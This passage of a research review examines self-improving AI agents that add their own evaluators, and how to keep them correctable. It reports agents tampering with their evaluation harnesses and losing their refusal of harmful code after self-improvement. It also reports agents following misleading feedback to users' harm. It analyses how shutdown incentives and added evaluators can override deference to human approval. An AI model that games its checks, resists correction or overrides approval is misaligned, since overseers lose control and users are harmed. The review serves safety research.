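These studies measure success by task scores, agreement with human labels or the approval of other AI judges. A higher score does not show whether an agent still refuses harmful requests or behaves well in situations the benchmark leaves out. It also may not reflect a real improvement. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), an AI auditor flagged edits that compromised evaluation or another part of the improvement process in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. The rate for Hyperagents was 74%.

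Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety directly, before and after agents changed themselves. They call self-improvement that causes unintended harm *misevolution*. The agents changed their own models, memories, tools or workflows but did not add evaluators, so the findings apply to that case only by analogy.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems, none of which called for harmful code, and stored the strategies it learned. Its weights did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the three rounds and 54.4% afterward, with access to the stored strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

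Training had a similar effect. Models that trained on tasks they had made up became less safe on every safety benchmark in the comparison. Shao and colleagues tested two such models every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. A developer who checked only the skills that training was meant to improve could have missed these changes.

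In another experiment, which comes closer to adding an evaluator, researchers gave language models a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the kind of action that had earned good feedback, even though it now harmed the user or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and a medical agent whose reassuring answers had received good feedback told someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

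The stored feedback had the lowest level of authority, since it only informed the models. But unlike the research agent, a language model has no separate u1 to weigh such evidence, so feedback meant to inform its choice can end up determining that choice.

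## Keeping new evaluators open to human correction

An agent that drifts as its feedback accumulates is less dangerous if people can still correct it. Once the agent adds its own evaluators, people need to be able to correct those too.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, even though most goals give an agent reasons to resist it. They study a simple kind of correction, a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function for the task, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another for shutting down safely, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

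1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The fourth condition matters most for added evaluators. Soares and colleagues say more generally that programmers must remain able to correct the system as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. How hard this is depends on the evaluator's authority. If the research agent's promise score only informs the agent, stopping the agent also stops the score from having any effect. If the score runs on separate machines and releases results by itself, the button must stop it too. And if the agent has trained its idea generator on the score, people must also correct the generator.

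### Utility indifference

If the agent expects less utility from being shut down than from working, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If it expects more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers. *Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by compensating the agent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if someone does. For each action a,

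f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The agent then expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up anything to make sure the button works on what it builds. In the paper's example, an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

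The same thing would happen with a promise score that runs on separate machines. Suppose making the score obey the button lowers the research agent's U_N by 0.1 units, while U_S is much higher if the score obeys.

| | Score ignores the button | Score obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9.9 |
| U_S if someone presses | 0 | 100 |
| Compensation f | 10 | −90.1 |
| Total if someone presses | 10 | 9.9 |

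The compensation cancels the whole difference in U_S, so the agent builds the score that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the loss in U_S.

Indifference also gives an agent an incentive to add an evaluator that shuts it down after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 units of U_N for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm, in effect a crude evaluator, that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects 10, because its compensation for a press equals what it would expect without one.

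Soares and colleagues think a different form of reasoning might fix this second problem, but that the first is harder to fix because the compensation is central to the technique. They also find it unclear how much an agent should sacrifice to satisfy the fourth condition. An agent that put this condition above everything else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

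They also do not favour penalising an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons, since it would then have a reason to look for something that does the same job without meeting the penalty's definition of an agent. An evaluator might be such a loophole, because it need not count as an agent.

### Safety objectives in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an agent five separate objectives, ranked by priority. In each round, the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or shut itself off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on the five objectives. The weights below are invented but satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

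| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0, or down to −1 if the move changes the chance that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0, or down to −1 if the move changes a set of side measures | 5 |
| Task usefulness | −1 to 1 | 1 |

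The gaps between the weights enforce the order. An agent that waits instead of acting alone gains 2 × 10 = 20 on deference. At worst, it loses 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, so waiting wins by at least 1. The same calculation gives truthfulness a margin of 12 − 5 − 2 = 5. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, low impact has a margin of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has minimal impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. When the agent has learned its scores and plans imperfectly, the chance that it breaks one of these rules is at most

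ε · (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3),

where the Δs are the three margins and ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned sum. With both errors at 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16%. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the proof uses the largest error on any history, which is much harder to keep small.

Waiting for approval helps only if the people who give it are attentive. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The overseer approves everything, so the agent acts and does harm even though it is fully corrigible.

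### Many rounds and new agents

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. The new agents are corrigible because the paper defines the "spawn" action so that they inherit all five objectives. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent would choose to build corrigible successors. The definition also does not obviously cover an evaluator that the agent writes and runs as an ordinary program.

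The proof for many rounds also needs each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one round. With γ = 0.9, this is 18M, but no margin can be larger than 2M. Nayebi notes that larger weights alone cannot solve the problem when γ is at least ½, and suggests limiting the rewards. In fact, all three margins can be large enough only if γ is below 1/11, so the agent must give the next round less than 1/11 of the weight it gives the current one.

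The bound on failure also grows quickly because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.09, this factor is 1 for one round, about 12 for two and about 136 for three. As with Tětek and colleagues' ε-optimizer, the theorem limits errors by their value at launch, so later errors can be larger. An agent that runs for months might still behave well, but the theorem is little reason to expect it.

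If an attacker has overwritten the agent's objectives, no general test can determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. To prove this, Nayebi takes any program and builds an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops. A test that worked on every agent would also determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. Nayebi also proves that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. But an evaluator that affects the agent's behavior only in rare cases could pass such a check and cause problems later.

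The impossibility result concerns arbitrary agents. Designers could avoid it for evaluators by allowing only simple ones, such as a network of fixed size that always returns a number. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions on whole agents, but restricting only the added evaluators would presumably limit the agent less. Designers would still need to know how the agent uses the number each evaluator returns.

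### Inserting a new evaluator into the order

Nayebi's proofs assume that the objectives and weights stay fixed, so applying them to an added evaluator is an inference. Suppose the research agent uses the five objectives above and adds a promise score between −1 and 1 with weight w. The weighted score can be up to 2w higher for the wrong action than for the right one, which would reduce each margin by the same amount. All three margins are guaranteed to stay positive only if w is below 0.25.

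The proof fails even with w = 1, where the promise score counts no more than the task. A plan with an impact penalty of 0.5 loses 2.5, but could gain 2 each on the task and the promise score. An evaluator near the bottom of the order can therefore override objectives far above it, because only the weights enforce the order. Comparing the objectives one at a time, strictly in order, would prevent this. The promise score would then only break ties, which are common here because every truthful, low-impact plan that waits for approval gets the same four safety scores.

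A new evaluator that outweighs deference could override the need for approval. With w = 20, it could add up to 40 in favour of acting alone, while deference adds 20 in favour of waiting. Even an evaluator meant to improve safety, such as one that estimates the harm caused by delay, could do this.

The agent could also put the new evaluator inside an existing objective. If the evaluator becomes part of task usefulness and the combined score stays between −1 and 1, the margins do not change. The evaluator's mistakes may lead the agent to do the wrong task, but the agent still waits for approval. If the evaluator instead scores truthfulness, its mistakes add to the error in the learned sum and weaken the guarantee.

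In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi adds a side measure that checks whether the five objectives and their weights are unchanged. If this is one of two yes-or-no measures, the penalty for changing the objectives is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the agent could gain on the task.

The measure also counts changes that the agent persuades people to make, so the agent would have a reason not to propose a new objective, even for people to approve, and people would have to start such changes themselves. A promise score that guides the agent's search without joining the five objectives might not trigger the measure. Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

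### When feedback stops working

An agent can wait for approval, accept every correction and still not change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying agent can keep passing tests while feedback loses its effect. The paper calls an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections after any series of permitted changes to itself. An agent can lose this ability even if it has no motive to resist correction.

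Added evaluators could cause this in several ways. Suppose the research agent trains on both human corrections and its promise score, and each of ten self-modifications halves the weight on corrections because this raises the promise score. Corrections then have less than a thousandth of their original weight, even though the agent still trains on them. A score used to approve self-modifications could also block any change that would restore the weight. Or the agent could have so many evaluators that it fits each correction as a special case. If people marked ten results as trivial, it would stop releasing those ten but keep releasing others like them.

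Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on artificial data. They trained one classifier within a fixed limit and let another continue past it. Both were about 92% accurate. When they gave each the same small set of corrections, accuracy on new correction cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second.

This is weak evidence, because the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and neither classifier modified itself or added an evaluator. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience (*loss of plasticity*). This research makes the concern plausible, but does not show that self-modifying agents would choose changes that worsen this loss.

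The paper proposes tests of how an agent responds to correction. One applies a fixed set of corrections and measures how much the agent changes. Another checks whether the agent can unlearn a particular behaviour with a limited number of examples and limited computation.

For the research agent, developers could make two copies, one with the promise score and one without. Suppose trivial results make up 40% of what each copy releases. The developers give both copies the same 50 corrections and then test them on new topics, because an agent that had only memorised the corrections would do well on the old ones. If the share of trivial results falls to 10% in the copy without the score but only to 35% in the copy with it, the score is interfering with correction, even if both copies do equally well on ordinary tests. The comparison could still mislead developers if a model recognised the test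 and learned from corrections only while they were watching.

Wang and colleagues would reject any self-modification that makes the agent less teachable than a set minimum, even if it improves performance. They also suggest reserving some of the agent's capacity for corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up. These protections, like the capacity gate in their earlier work, fail if the agent can rewrite them.

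### Proposing without installing

An agent could design critics and test them in a sandbox, while only people or a separate system could install them. Wang and colleagues list sandboxed proposals and external approval among the ways to protect a gate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success also depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that had drifted in unproductive directions.

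A current example is MOSS, which rewrites an agent's source code. It needs the user's approval before it deploys an update, and can undo an update that fails health checks (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*). As in Nayebi's example, this approval provides no protection if the user approves everything. To judge a new critic, the user would need to know what it may decide, how the agent behaves without it, and whether it improves the agent's results.

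### An external supervisor

Developers can also have another model do some of the checking. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues added a supervisor to two systems in which language models invent tasks, solve them and train on the results. The supervisor, a separate language model, reviewed the tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the outcomes. It pointed out errors and risks but did not provide solutions. The system then put a summary of these comments into the prompt for the next training step.

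The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against the two models with the largest safety gains. It also shows how often each model avoided repeating an action that had earned good feedback but would now do harm, using the test from Shao and colleagues.

| Measure | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With a fixed safety prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, 4B model | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
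| Harmful requests that succeeded, 8B model | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Resistance to misleading feedback, 4B model | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Resistance to misleading feedback, 8B model | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

In the other four models, the supervisor reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 0.6 to 4.9 points compared with self-training alone. In all six models, average coding and mathematics scores changed by less than two points. Comments on whether solutions had worked mattered most, and removing them worsened results by 14.3% on average.

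These results suggest that external supervision can limit drift but not always prevent it. Three of the six models still resisted misleading feedback less well than before self-training. The supervisor could only advise through the prompt and could not block an update. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the models remained open to later correction, and the models did not add evaluators.

### Acceptance rules

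Cai and colleagues study rules for accepting changes to an agent's *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. A new evaluator could be one such change. Their main rule separates tasks the agent used to fail from those it used to complete. Let Z be the agent's failure rate, L the contribution to its average reward from improvements on the failed tasks, and δ the largest average change allowed on the others. The overall gain is then at least

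L − (1 − Z)·δ.

If Z is 0.4, L is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the agent gains at least 0.07. The rule accepts a change only if this lower bound stays positive after allowing for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the rule accepts a change that does not help, and show that the guaranteed gains add up over successive changes.

The guarantee assumes a fixed task reward, so it does not cover an evaluator that replaces the reward. It also does not cover teachability, so a critic that raised task scores while making the agent ignore corrections could pass, unless developers combined the rule with a test of whether the agent still responds to correction.

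An acceptance rule that inspected only new components would also miss an old promise score that the agent had started using to approve self-modifications. Developers would need to retest an evaluator whenever the agent uses it for a new kind of decision, and to test for the errors that matter in that decision. Before the agent uses the score to filter ideas, developers could carry out a random sample of the ideas it rejects. Before the agent uses it to train the idea generator, they could save a copy of the old generator and run the correction test on a newly trained one. Before the agent uses it to approve self-modifications, they could check whether it accepts proposals they know to be harmful, such as one to remove the replication step. Cai and colleagues similarly require fresh reference data after each accepted change.

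### Gates that are too slow

Such gates may block useful improvements, and Cai and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. Their system generated 288 proposed changes to an agent that solves Python problems, and the validation rule accepted two. In repeated tests on other tasks, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the system had generated them. These figures are uncertain, and a stricter check of three promising candidates confirmed only one. The rule had rejected that candidate because it could confirm an improvement of only 0.038, below the required 0.05.

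The main rule can also stop improvement. If every task either succeeds or fails and δ is 0.05, the rule accepts nothing once the failure rate falls below about 4.8%, even with perfect measurement. A second rule, which measures how much performance each candidate loses on the old tasks, avoids this limit. But the remaining gains shrink as the agent nears perfect performance, so confirming them takes more tests.

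Wang and colleagues accept that keeping an agent teachable may lower its performance. They compare this to a car's braking distance, which drivers accept so that they can respond to surprises. This is a good reason to use gates where mistakes would be serious, but not to test every change equally. Ren and colleagues note that changes to an agent's prompts, memory and tools are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model itself. Developers could therefore let the agent try low-authority evaluators freely and save the slow tests for evaluators that train the model or approve self-modifications.

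Supervision need not take much time. In the ANCHOR experiments, reviewing about 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit. Even with full review, the average training step for the 8B model took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4.

The objection that gates will fall behind as agents become more capable is harder to answer. ANCHOR's supervisor had 30 billion parameters and the largest model it supervised had 14 billion, so the experiments do not show that a supervisor could keep correcting an agent more capable than itself. Stronger supervisors improved most of the results further, but only modestly.
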